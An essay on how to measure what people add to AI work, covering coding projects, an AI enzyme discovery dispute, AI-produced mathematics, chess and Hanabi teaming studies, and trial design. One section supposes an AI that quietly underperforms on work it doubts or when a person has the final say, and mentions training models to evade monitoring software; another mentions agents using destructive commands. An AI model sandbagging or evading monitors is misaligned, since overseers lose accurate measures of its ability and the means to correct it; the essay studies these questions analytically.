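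Engineer's Codex explains that AI has an advantage in rewriting software because the old program serves as a specification for the new one. Agents still tend to miss the old program's undocumented behavior. A new product has no such specification, so its makers have to discover through trial and error how it should work and which parts it needs. The small share of human time in these two projects is therefore weak evidence that people would have as little to do in designing a new product.

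### Who guided the enzyme search?

The people involved in the Bun and Copilot projects described what they did, but in another case the parties disagree about what people did. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

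Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). These statements address the worry about copying better than the question of human guidance.

A little guidance can greatly improve a search. Suppose the databases contain 1,000 families of genes, one family holds the new system, and the agents have time to examine 100. Without guidance, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If a biologist correctly tells them to look among 200 of the families, their chance rises to 50 per cent. A report that agents did 21 hours of searching would be accurate, but it would not show that one sentence from her raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points.

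A full record of the instructions would show whether anyone gave such a hint, but not whether the agents needed it. To find that out, Anthropic or someone else would have to repeat the search several times without the hint, using a model that had not since learned about the discovery. The search took less than a day, so this would be much easier than repeating most scientific projects. But it would not settle the dispute about credit, because a search that succeeded without guidance could still have found something the Copenhagen team found first.

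### Hours, interventions and removal

When researchers can't run the AI alone, they might instead measure human involvement, most easily by recording hours of work and the number of interventions. The human contribution, however, is how much worse the result would be without people.

| Measure | Bun | Copilot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human time | Three hours of planning, then monitoring for most of 11 days | About three weeks for Toub, plus his colleagues' time | Shows effort but not what it achieved |
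| Number of interventions | Several changes to the agents' instructions | Reviews of 128 sets of changes | Counts a vital correction and a trivial one equally |
| Loss when people are removed | Unknown | Unknown | Requires running the project again |

Counting the hours people work helps in estimating what a project costs. If those hours keep falling while the results stay good, people are probably doing less of the work. But the remaining hours may be the important ones. Toub's three weeks amount to about 120 working hours, or one hour for every 6,700 lines of new code, but this ratio doesn't show that the agents could have managed without him.

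A count of human interventions includes only those that people record. Amplifying, a site that tracks the use of AI coding tools, followed 115,560 sets of changes that Copilot's coding agent proposed between August and early October 2026. People merged 68.2 per cent of them, but only 4.2 per cent of the merged changes had a formal review on GitHub. Someone may have read the others carefully without leaving a record, or approved them at a glance. A count of reviews can also miss a person's decision not to merge a bad change, which may be her most useful contribution.

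Like most of the experiments on short tasks, studies of coding agents often measure what the AI adds to people's work rather than the human contribution. In May 2025, Microsoft began testing whether a coding agent could contribute meaningfully to the core software of .NET, its programming platform.

The right measure is how much worse the result gets without people, but measuring this is expensive. At Sumner's prices, running the Bun translation 20 times, ten with a supervisor and ten without, would cost about $3.3 million. The supervisor would also get better with practice. By the second run, Sumner would forbid the destructive commands before the agents could use them, so later runs would measure the contribution of a more experienced supervisor.

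Copying the project when a person wants to intervene would take fewer resources. One copy continues with her intervention and the other without it, and the researcher compares them when both are finished. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained their chess manager in a similar way. For Bun, this comparison would have shown whether the project would have failed without the rule against elaborate workarounds or only taken a few days longer.

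The results of such comparisons can't simply be added together. If a project needs both a good plan and a careful final check to succeed, each appears to account for 100 per cent of the result, because removing either makes the project fail. Now suppose two reviewers would each catch the same fatal mistake. Removing either one changes nothing, so each appears to contribute nothing, even though removing both would make the project fail.

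How long people stay away also matters. A software team could take a week off and find its agents working as well as before. After a year away, it might find the code so tangled that each new feature took twice as long to add. A short trial without people would miss this slowdown, but a trial long enough to detect it would again mean a long wait for results.

Faster AI shortens part of that wait. Once agents can do a year of programming in 11 days, researchers can repeat the project, copy it halfway through and compare the results within a month. They can't speed up the outside world's response in the same way. Researchers still have to follow patients in a drug trial for years, and companies have to wait to find out whether customers come back.

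## What if people decide what counts as a good outcome?

For much of what people want from AI, their own judgment is at least part of what makes a result good. If a customer dislikes a café, for example, an expert can't prove her wrong by praising the coffee beans. An open-ended task has no agreed score, and deciding what counts as success is part of the work. People might therefore remain necessary even after they could no longer improve anything an AI did.

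Genewein and colleagues raised this objection to their own human-obsolescence definition. They wrote that even if people could no longer add cognitive work to a superintelligence, producing things that people find useful and worthwhile would still require people to use it, so people would be far from obsolete. They therefore kept their other definition, which compares AI with large groups of experts.

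Stating a preference is different from improving a performance, and the formula for human contribution already accounts for this. The AI alone gets no human input after someone sets the task, and the human-AI team gets the same task, so whatever the person supplied by setting it is in both scores and cancels out. Similarly, a self-driving taxi may need a passenger to enter an address but no help with the driving. The objection that people decide what counts as a good outcome is therefore a good argument against the name "human obsolescence" but a weak one against the test.

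The definition that Genewein and colleagues kept depends on people in the same way. It requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks "of human interest", so a task counts only if it interests people.

### When finding out what one wants is the work

The reply assumes that a person can say what she wants before the work begins, and often she can't. Suppose a client asks an AI to design a four-bedroom house for a sloping plot. Eight designs fit her instructions, but she would be happy with only one, and the AI can't tell which. A guess would have a one-in-eight chance of pleasing her, but asking her three yes-or-no questions, each of which rules out half of the remaining designs, would identify the right one.

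By the formula, her answers contributed 87.5 points, because she gave them after setting the task. But if the tester counts the questions as part of setting the task, her contribution is zero, even though she knows just as little about building houses in both cases. So for open-ended work, the result can depend on when the tester decides the task is set, and there may be no natural point to choose.

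The formal intelligence score that Genewein and colleagues use as a guide avoids this problem by assuming that every task comes with a reward function, a rule for awarding points based on what happens. If the client awards the points, an AI that does well will learn to ask her questions. She then counts as part of the AI's surroundings, like the slope of the plot, rather than as its partner.

A client who doesn't know the answers herself is a harder case. She may discover that she hates dark corridors only when she walks through a model of the house. An AI that had studied thousands of people in new homes might predict this better than she could. Suppose 90 per cent of clients still like their house five years later if the AI picks it, compared with 70 per cent if they choose for themselves. If the score is the share of clients who are happy later, letting them choose lowers it by 20 percentage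 points. This score treats a client's opinion as evidence about what will please her, which better evidence can replace. But if the score is whether clients got the house they chose, they can't be wrong, because it treats them as the people entitled to decide.

### Goals, judgment and authority

People can supply goals, judge results or hold authority that others accept. An AI could take over some of these roles, but not all.

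Many goals are means to something else. Someone who asks for a bridge usually wants to cross a river, and an AI might improve on her request by proposing a ferry. People can be quite bad at choosing such goals, so an AI could eventually choose them better. But she also wants some things for their own sake, such as living near her sister. An AI can't correct her about those in the same way, though it could tell her what she would have to give up to have them.

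When an editor says that readers will enjoy a novel, she is making a prediction that could turn out wrong, and an AI may predict readers' reactions better. But if a person's own approval is the score, her changes can only raise it. In the override formula, C = f(q − a), she replaces only the answers she disapproves of, so a is 0. If she always approves of her replacements, q is 1, and C equals f, the fraction of answers she changes. A manager who changes a tenth of an AI's letters would then contribute 10 percentage points, even if she only replaced "Regards" with "Best wishes".

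No AI could pass that test as long as one fussy person took part. A better test would let the customers who receive the letters score them. The manager could also score them months later, without knowing which versions were hers.

The authority to make a decision doesn't depend on making the best one. Altman's candidate definition of superintelligence includes doing a better job as US president than any person could. An AI might make better decisions about budgets, treaties and wars and still not be president, because the Constitution reserves the office for natural-born citizens and voters have to elect the president. If only decisions with legal force count, the AI scores zero on its own. If a president signed everything it recommended, the score would rise to the value of the AI's decisions, even though she used no judgment of her own.

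A tester could separate authority from judgment by comparing two elected presidents who have the same AI. Suppose the results score 90 when one president signs everything the AI proposes and 88 when the other signs only what she agrees with. The second president's judgment lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing her with an AI that holds no office, and so scores 0, would credit her with 88 points, because that comparison includes the effect of her authority.

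A president's signature still matters. People who voted against her usually obey the law anyway, partly because they accept how she was elected and can vote her out later. An AI would not gain that acceptance just by having better policies, and a president who signed whatever the AI proposed might lose that acceptance. If Altman meant only that an AI would make better decisions than any president, his definition should refer to the decisions and leave out the presidency.

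### Problems that people chose

People's preferences might seem to matter little in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong. A computer can check proofs written in Lean, a programming language designed for this. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, covering 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

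*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 per cent. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for an average result cost between $100 and $1,000.

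This is close to a record of AI working alone, since people did very little after setting the tasks. OpenAI named two results that didn't follow its standard procedure, and a person edited the write-up of one of them to make it easier to read. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. For the others, outsiders can't check whether a prompt contained a useful hint, and that question is also unanswered for Anthropic's enzyme search.

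Before the model started, mathematicians had stated the problems and worked out over many years which ones were important. AI can do some of that sorting too. Leech and colleagues mention an AI ranking of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and the release includes proofs for 90 of them. However, the ranking may be based largely on what mathematicians had written about the problems, so it doesn't show that AI could have set these goals without people.

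If the goal is to solve problems that people have chosen, we don't know how much people could improve the result. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems, which leaves more than 3,600 where a mathematician's advice might have helped. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same problems again, with and without a mathematician's advice.

### Proofs and understanding

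Many mathematicians don't think solving problems is the goal of mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but wrote that doing so is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They also warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers could harm the field.

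The declaration appeared nearly four weeks before the 722 manuscripts. Howlett writes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

Mathematicians don't seem to have changed their goal because AI had reached the old one, since some had already described their work in terms of human understanding. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, a Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding". Three months before the declaration, Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, called expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

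The suspicion is more justified for universities and journals than for individual mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently.

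Mathematicians don't all share one goal, either. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who work on problems in order to understand. He counts himself among those whose view the declaration might seem to reject. His research group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them. He concedes that language models now prove theorems without the group's insights, but he still thinks it's worthwhile to learn how people do it.

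One of the October results shows that a result can meet one of the two goals without meeting the other. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because nobody could find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from the fractions. The model settled the question in 62 pages without using such a formula. This satisfies people who wanted the answer, but not those who hoped the search would turn up the formula.

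If the goal is human understanding, people have to be involved because they are the ones who must understand. But that doesn't make them the AI's partners, just as a patient doesn't improve a medicine by taking it. The open question is whether mathematicians can explain an AI's proof to other people better than the AI can.

The medallists wrote that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians developed them and connected them to the rest of the field. The October papers are some evidence against this, because the proof about fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. AI can evidently build on its own ideas, though this doesn't mean people understand them.

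Doğan doubts that AI will become extremely good at proofs while remaining poor at everything else mathematicians do. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding was never complete. Some accepted proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. He expects it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces. That work would be a human contribution, at least until AI can do it.

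Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have received credit for new proofs. Researchers could also score these explanations in the test. They could have one group of students study an AI's explanation of a theorem and another group study a version that a mathematician had improved. If the first group then solved 50 per cent of a set of related problems and the second solved 62 per cent, the mathematician's contribution would be +12 percentage points, even if she had nothing to add to the proof itself.

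Such a test would probably have shown room for improvement in the October papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better citations, explanations and presentation in future releases.

Some of the understanding comes only from attempting a problem yourself. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two cubes add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. He failed, but he noticed patterns in the differences between successive powers, and having found these patterns himself helped him understand the related topics much better years later. An AI can't have that experience for him. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worries in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI will cause mathematicians to lose direct experience of understanding.

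If the goal is for a person to learn by trying, C is positive however intelligent the AI is, because the goal can't be met without the person. A positive C in this case is not evidence that the AI lacks ability, just as a walker's wish to climb a mountain on foot is not evidence that a helicopter flies badly.

| Goal in mathematics | What the score would measure | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|
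| Solve problems that people chose | Share of problems solved correctly | Unknown, because nobody has compared the AI with and without mathematicians |
| Help people understand | What people can do after studying the result | Positive if mathematicians can improve the AI's explanations |
| Learn by trying | What the person who tried has learned | Positive by definition |
| Choose problems worth solving | How much the answers help later research | Unknown, and may take decades to find out |

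### Is AI falling behind on open-ended work?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). If they are right, people might have nothing to add to AI's proofs long before they have nothing to add to its decisions about what to research. Kapoor and colleagues have started testing AI agents on long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

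Those results came out in July 2026, before OpenAI began training the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so they may be out of date. They also don't measure whether an experienced researcher advising the agents could have turned the rejected papers into good ones.

There is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at work that people have to judge. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators judge freelance projects, rose about sixteenfold in about a year, and AI beat elite debaters at changing people's minds. These results suggest that AI isn't generally weak at work that a computer can't check. They are much weaker evidence of whether AI can find a goal worth pursuing, because in both cases someone had already told the AI what to achieve.

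Whether the gap is growing can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose AI's success rate rises from 60 to 95 per cent on verifiable tasks and from 5 to 40 per cent on open-ended ones. The difference is 55 points both before and after. The gap has narrowed if one compares success rates, because AI goes from being 12 times as likely to succeed on a verifiable task as on an open-ended one to 2.4 times as likely, but it has widened if one compares failure rates, because AI goes from failing 2.4 times as often on open-ended tasks to failing 12 times as often. Failures are more relevant to human contribution, because people can improve the result only where AI falls short.

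People can also make an open-ended task more verifiable by writing down what they want. The doctors who helped build HealthBench wrote criteria for medical replies. AI developers can then train models to meet such criteria, which reduces how much people can improve the models' replies on the test. Anything the doctors valued but forgot to write down doesn't affect the score.

### When the AI isn't trying

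If an AI isn't doing its best, a person can improve its results without knowing anything the AI doesn't. Suppose a model has ethical doubts about some kinds of research and does worse work in those areas without saying so. It completes 10 per cent of a set of coding tasks, but would complete 16 per cent if it tried.

A supervisor who can't program might notice that the model has dropped a working solution and tell it to carry on. If the score rises from 10 to 16 per cent, her contribution is +6 points, the same as if she had corrected the code herself. To separate effort from knowledge, a tester can split the contribution in two:

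C = [V(AI trying) − V(AI alone)] + [V(team) − V(AI trying)].

If a skilled programmer took her place and the team reached 18 per cent, 6 of the 8 points would come from getting the model to try and 2 from the programmer's own knowledge. Only those 2 points would suggest the model lacked an ability that a person had, but all 8 would matter to someone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised.

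It is hard to measure how well the AI does when it tries. A tester could give the model equally difficult tasks that it has no doubts about, but if it held back on those too, its score would be lower than its full ability. The problem may also be hard to notice, because a model that quietly holds back can look like one that isn't good enough.

An unwilling AI could also work hard alone but hold back whenever a person had the final say. The team's score would then fall, and the tester might conclude that people had nothing to add.

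Getting the model to try harder doesn't always improve the outcome. If the task were to teach other models to evade the software that monitors them, some people might think the model should openly refuse. A supervisor who pushed it to finish the task would raise its score, but those people would say she had made the outcome worse.

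## What does the test miss when the work is done with other people?

A tester can remove the programmer from a coding task and still have a task to score. But a teacher needs pupils, a negotiator needs someone on the other side, and a manager needs a team, so removing everyone except the AI would leave no work to score.

The simplest fix is to treat everyone who would be there anyway as part of the task. Suppose an AI teaches one class of 30 pupils alone and teaches a similar class together with a human teacher. If the first class answers 70 per cent of the exam questions correctly and the second answers 74 per cent, the teacher added 4 percentage points. Similarly, a test of an AI president could keep the government's officials in both cases and add or remove only the human advisers.

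With this repair the subtraction works again, but the result now depends on who the other people are and how well the AI works with them. An AI that explains algebra well to a mathematician might confuse a class of 11-year-olds, and a less capable AI might teach them more.

### Sharing a chess game with a weaker player

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test whether the strongest engine is also the best partner for a weak player. The weak player was a version of Maia, the program that imitates people, set to play like someone rated 1100. About four in five players on the chess site Lichess are rated higher. The strong engine was a small version of Leela.

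They used two formats. In the tag team, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the partners can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The opposing team was always Leela paired with its own copy of Maia.

Hamade and colleagues built three engines to replace Leela as the strong partner. Tree looks ahead using only Maia's judgment, so its search favors the kind of moves Maia would make. Expector simulates what may happen next using models of the other players, and picks the option with the best average result. Attuned is a version of Leela retrained on games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

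All three beat Leela's team in both formats. Expector's team won 66.5 per cent of the points in the tag team, although Expector won only 14 per cent when it played Leela alone. Tree did best in hand and brain, with about 60 per cent, but won only 0.5 per cent alone. A second Maia in the strong role lost, so being weak was not enough to make a good partner.

In the tag team, Expector gave up some strength on its own moves and got better moves from its weak partner, Maia, in return. Expector lowered its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But its partner lowered it by only 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by the Maia on Leela's team.

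Some of that gap came from setting traps for the other side's weak player. In hand and brain, Tree's partner played slightly worse moves than it would have chosen without guidance, and Tree's team seems to have won because its opponents made mistakes more often. Tree's team would probably lose much of this advantage against a team without a weak player.

The engines' success also depended on how well they modelled their partner's habits. Hamade and colleagues paired Expector with partners that imitated 23 particular Lichess players, but had it plan only for a typical player of similar strength. Its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, though it was still clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. The engines designed for Maia lost when they were paired with a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but played in a very different style.

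No people played in these games, but the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he also often chooses a worse move because it suits his partner better.

The weak partner in these formats can't defer, and neither could the Go professionals paired with AlphaGo. But the experiments do show that the human contribution, C, is a poor guide to choosing an AI. Suppose one engine scores 90 alone and 50 with a weak partner, and another scores 70 alone and 60 with the same partner. C is −40 for the first and −10 for the second. The first is the better choice if it can play alone, and the second is better if the partner has to take part, so choosing between them requires the scores as well as C.

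### Handing over unfinished work

Jon Kleinberg, a Cornell computer scientist and one of Hamade's co-authors, discussed such problems in November 2026 on the KQED podcast episode *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)*. According to its introduction, even brilliant AI collaborators can set people up to fail by making decisions they don't understand or leaving them with tasks they can't finish. In the tag team, this happens when Leela plays a strong move that works only if the next player finds a difficult follow-up.

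Kleinberg also worked with Greenwood, Levy and colleagues on a theory of handing decisions to an AI. Their paper, *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), considers a person who decides case by case whether to act herself or let an AI act without checking its choice. The person and the AI each have information that the other lacks.

Suppose the task is to set the highest price worth paying for a plane ticket. For a business trip, the right limit is always $600. For a holiday, it is $200 when fares are low and $400 when they are high. The traveller knows which kind of trip it is, and the AI knows only whether fares are low or high. The four combinations of trip type and fare level are equally common. The penalty is the square of the error in dollars, as in the model of Greenwood and colleagues.

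The AI that does best alone has to compromise between holidays and business trips, so it sets a limit of $400 when fares are low and $500 when they are high. The traveller does better on both kinds of trip, so she never uses it. A second AI ignores business trips and always sets the right limit for a holiday. She lets it handle her holidays and books business trips herself.

| AI | Average penalty, AI alone | What the traveller hands over | Average penalty, team |
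|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to do best alone | 25,000 | Nothing | 5,000 |
| Designed for holidays | 50,000 | Holidays | 0 |

The second AI does twice as badly alone, but its team makes no mistakes. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate can outperform the best standalone AI as a teammate by any margin. In this example, the person also looks more important when she works with the better teammate, because she removes a penalty of 50,000 instead of 20,000. A large human contribution can therefore be a sign that someone designed the AI to work well with people.

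The order of the work may matter too. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) simulates projects in which a person and an AI take turns searching for solutions. When a capable person started and the AI continued, the average result was better than the best result from the opposite order. The simulated person paid attention mainly to recent ideas, so an AI that went first could produce more than 3.5 times as many partial solutions as the person used. This finding depends on that assumption about memory, and a real person might avoid the problem by asking the AI for a short list. Still, a test in which people only finish what an AI started could underestimate what they can add.

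### Private codes in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a popular test of cooperation because all the players share one score. They build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to point out, for example, all the red cards in a partner's hand. The game ends if they play a third card that doesn't fit.

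A good player reads more into a hint than its literal content. If her partner uses a scarce hint on one red card, he may well want her to play it. Two AIs that train together can develop such conventions in forms that others may not understand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes one program that used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and another that took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

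The researchers asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with each of two programs. One program had trained by self-play, which means playing with copies of itself.

| Partner of the self-play program | Average score |
|---|---|
| Itself | 23.99 |
| Programs that differed only in the random numbers used in training | 20.99 |
| People | 9.15 |

The second program had trained by a method called other-play, and people scored 15.75 with it. In a simpler game that shows the idea, two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies that train together can settle on any of the nine. But with a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random, they match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever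 is the sensible choice because only it stands out. In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so they can't build a code on a particular colour.

When a person replaces one of two self-play copies, the team's score falls by almost 15 points. Subtracting the score without her from the score with her gives her a large negative contribution, mainly because she doesn't know the code the copies use with each other and had no chance to learn it in one game. A group of AIs could seem to have made people obsolete just because nobody else could follow what they were doing.

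Other-play doesn't remove every private code. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that programs trained with other-play scored 23.98 with themselves in three-player games, but 12.18 in teams with a program that imitates people. Off-belief learning trains a program to treat its partner's earlier moves as if they had been random, so it first relies only on what each hint literally reveals. Later rounds of training gradually add conventions.

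In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) paired several programs with human-like partners trained on more than 100,000 games between people. In two-player games, a program trained by off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points, close to the 22.76 that the human-like partners averaged with each other. A self-play program averaged 10.16. These scores aren't comparable with those from the board game club, because Dizdarević and colleagues gave zero points for any game that ended with a third mistake.

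General-purpose language models seem to have less trouble with private codes. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* and found that mixed teams scored between what the weaker and the stronger model each scored when playing with copies of itself. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. None of these teams included a person, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

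What a person contributes to shared work can also depend on how the AI communicates with her. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) reanalysed more than 2,000 games from a 2017 study in which people played with one of three AIs. For every card a person played, they calculated how likely it was to fail if hints had only their literal meaning. This likelihood was about 40 per cent with all three AIs. In fact, the cards failed 14.4 per cent of the time with an AI that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4 per cent with one that did not. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the advantage of the intent-reasoning AIs also appeared when the same people played with different AIs.

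Some recent studies of mixed teams ask people what they think of their partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two artificial agents, to help develop questionnaires about cooperation. Such ratings can show whether people want to keep working with an AI, but they can't replace the score. Fukushima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred agents that followed fixed rules to agents that had learned by trial and error, although scores were similar with both.

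### Which person should the tester remove?

Each example so far has had one person to add or remove. With several people, "remove the human" can mean different things. Suppose an AI plans the merger of two hospitals' emergency departments, and its plan scores 90. A doctor from either hospital can't improve it alone. But two doctors working together, one from each hospital, discover that their hospitals use the same code for different emergencies, and the score rises to 100.

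Each doctor's measured contribution is zero if the tester adds doctors to the AI one at a time, but 10 points if the tester starts with the full group and removes one. As with separate interventions in a long project, these results can't simply be added together.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way to divide a group's result among its members. Each member's share is the change in the score when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Three members can join in six orders. Here, any group without the AI scores zero.

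| Order of joining | AI | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, doctor 1, doctor 2 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| AI, doctor 2, doctor 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Doctor 1, AI, doctor 2 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Doctor 2, AI, doctor 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Doctor 1, doctor 2, AI | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor 2, doctor 1, AI | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 93.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding, and the doctors get equal credit because their roles are the same. Together they get 6.7 points rather than 10 because the improvement also needed the AI, which shares the credit.

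The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bonus, but it is a poor test of whether people have anything to add, because it depends on what they could do without the AI. If the two doctors could produce a plan scoring 60 together, but still nothing separately, each doctor's value would rise from 3.3 to 13.3 points. Yet their help would still raise the AI's score only from 90 to 100.

DeepMind's human-obsolescence definition avoids this problem by comparing the AI alone with the AI and the whole group, which gives a contribution of 10. But this works only if the group includes both doctors. A tester could form more than a million groups from 20 candidates, and a tester who tried candidates only one at a time would never find this pair.

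### Is collaboration with AI a myth?

People may also be wrong about what they contributed. In *Why I Don't Believe In Centaurs*, the journalist Ian Leslie (2026) calls human-AI collaboration a myth. He discusses the provost of Dartmouth College, who resigned in October 2026 after a dispute over articles that a detection program had classed as mostly AI-written. The provost had said that AI tools did not identify the problem or replace his judgment. Leslie often hears people defend themselves this way, saying that the ideas are theirs and the AI only helped with the execution.

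Leslie objects that writing and thinking are too closely connected to separate in this way. Someone who drafts a paragraph finds out whether its idea makes sense, and often changes the idea. If an AI writes the draft, or even helps brainstorm, people may feel they did the thinking when they didn't. Leslie himself uses AI for research and proofreading.

This is a good reason to distrust people's accounts of their own contributions, but it doesn't show that they contribute nothing. An editor might greatly improve an AI's article by adding one sentence, even if she could not honestly call the article hers. On short professional tasks, people have often lowered the AI's score, which gives Leslie's scepticism some support. But freestyle chess teams outplayed the engines of their day, so "myth" is too strong a word for the general case.

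### When the other people respond

In most tests, the task stays the same however the AI behaves. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this prepares AIs poorly for a world in which people, institutions and other AIs react. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its makers treat everyone else as part of a fixed environment. Such an AI could solve every problem that stays fixed but fail to foresee how others would respond to its arrival.

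They imagine rival AIs that reserve restaurant tables for their users and learn to make extra bookings. Suppose a city has 100 free tables and 100 parties looking for one, and each AI tries to hold two tables until the last minute. The AIs for the first 50 parties book all 100 tables. Fifty tables stay empty and 50 parties go without dinner, although many of the AIs did exactly what their users wanted.

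Now suppose a person persuades one AI to release its spare table. The AI's user still has dinner, so the person hasn't improved that user's score, but she has added one dinner to the total for everyone. A test that scores each AI separately could find that people have nothing left to add even when they could still greatly improve the overall result.

Genewein and colleagues reply that their formal intelligence score includes cooperative tasks in which the surroundings change, so in principle an AI that maximized the score would not be solipsistic. But they agree that in practice, building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably take carefully designed training and evaluation that go beyond today's practice of scoring AI on many mostly static tasks. Joel Leibo of DeepMind is an author of both papers, so the two positions are closer than the reply may suggest.

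Trivedi and colleagues want testers to use other parties that adapt. In a negotiation, for example, the other negotiators would return for later rounds and remember how the AI had treated them. If the AI got a better price by bluffing in the first round, they might not believe it in the fifth. An adviser who had warned against the bluff would then make a positive contribution that a single-round test would miss.

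The people on the AI's team also adapt. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hospital where radiologists lose their skills because an AI does most of the reading, and so catch fewer of the errors it misses. Suppose the AI misreads 5 scans in 100, and the radiologists at first correct 2 of them without changing any correct readings, but ten years later correct none. The human contribution would have fallen from +2 points to zero, although the AI had not improved.

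## How could the threshold be tested, and what would it tell forecasters?

Any test of the threshold measures particular people working with a particular AI at a particular time, because what people contribute can change while the AI stays the same. The test can still be fair if the tester makes every choice that could affect the result before seeing any results. For example, a test could use tax returns for small companies, each of which an inspector would find either acceptable or not.

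### Setting up the test

The tester first states the domain, such as last year's tax returns for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and draws returns at random from a full list. Someone choosing by hand would probably pick tidy files, which leave people less to improve. A computer then randomly assigns each return to the AI alone or to a human-AI team. Otherwise, an office manager might send the hard cases to the accountants and make them look worse than they are.

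The accountants should have worked with this AI for months, under written rules that let them accept its return unchanged. Both conditions get the same deadline and computing budget. If an accountant costs $100 per return, the tester can add a third condition in which the AI gets an extra $100 of computing instead.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such trials go wrong, including model updates partway through and participants who use AI without permission. It recommends fixing the model version, monitoring what participants do and registering the analysis in advance. The guidelines are for trials of what AI adds to people, where a control group member who secretly uses a chatbot makes the AI look less useful. When the test is whether people can improve the AI's work, an accountant who secretly consults a rival AI makes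 people look more useful.

Someone then has to put all the returns into the same format, because an accountant's notes in the margin would reveal her involvement. Judges mark the returns without knowing who prepared them.

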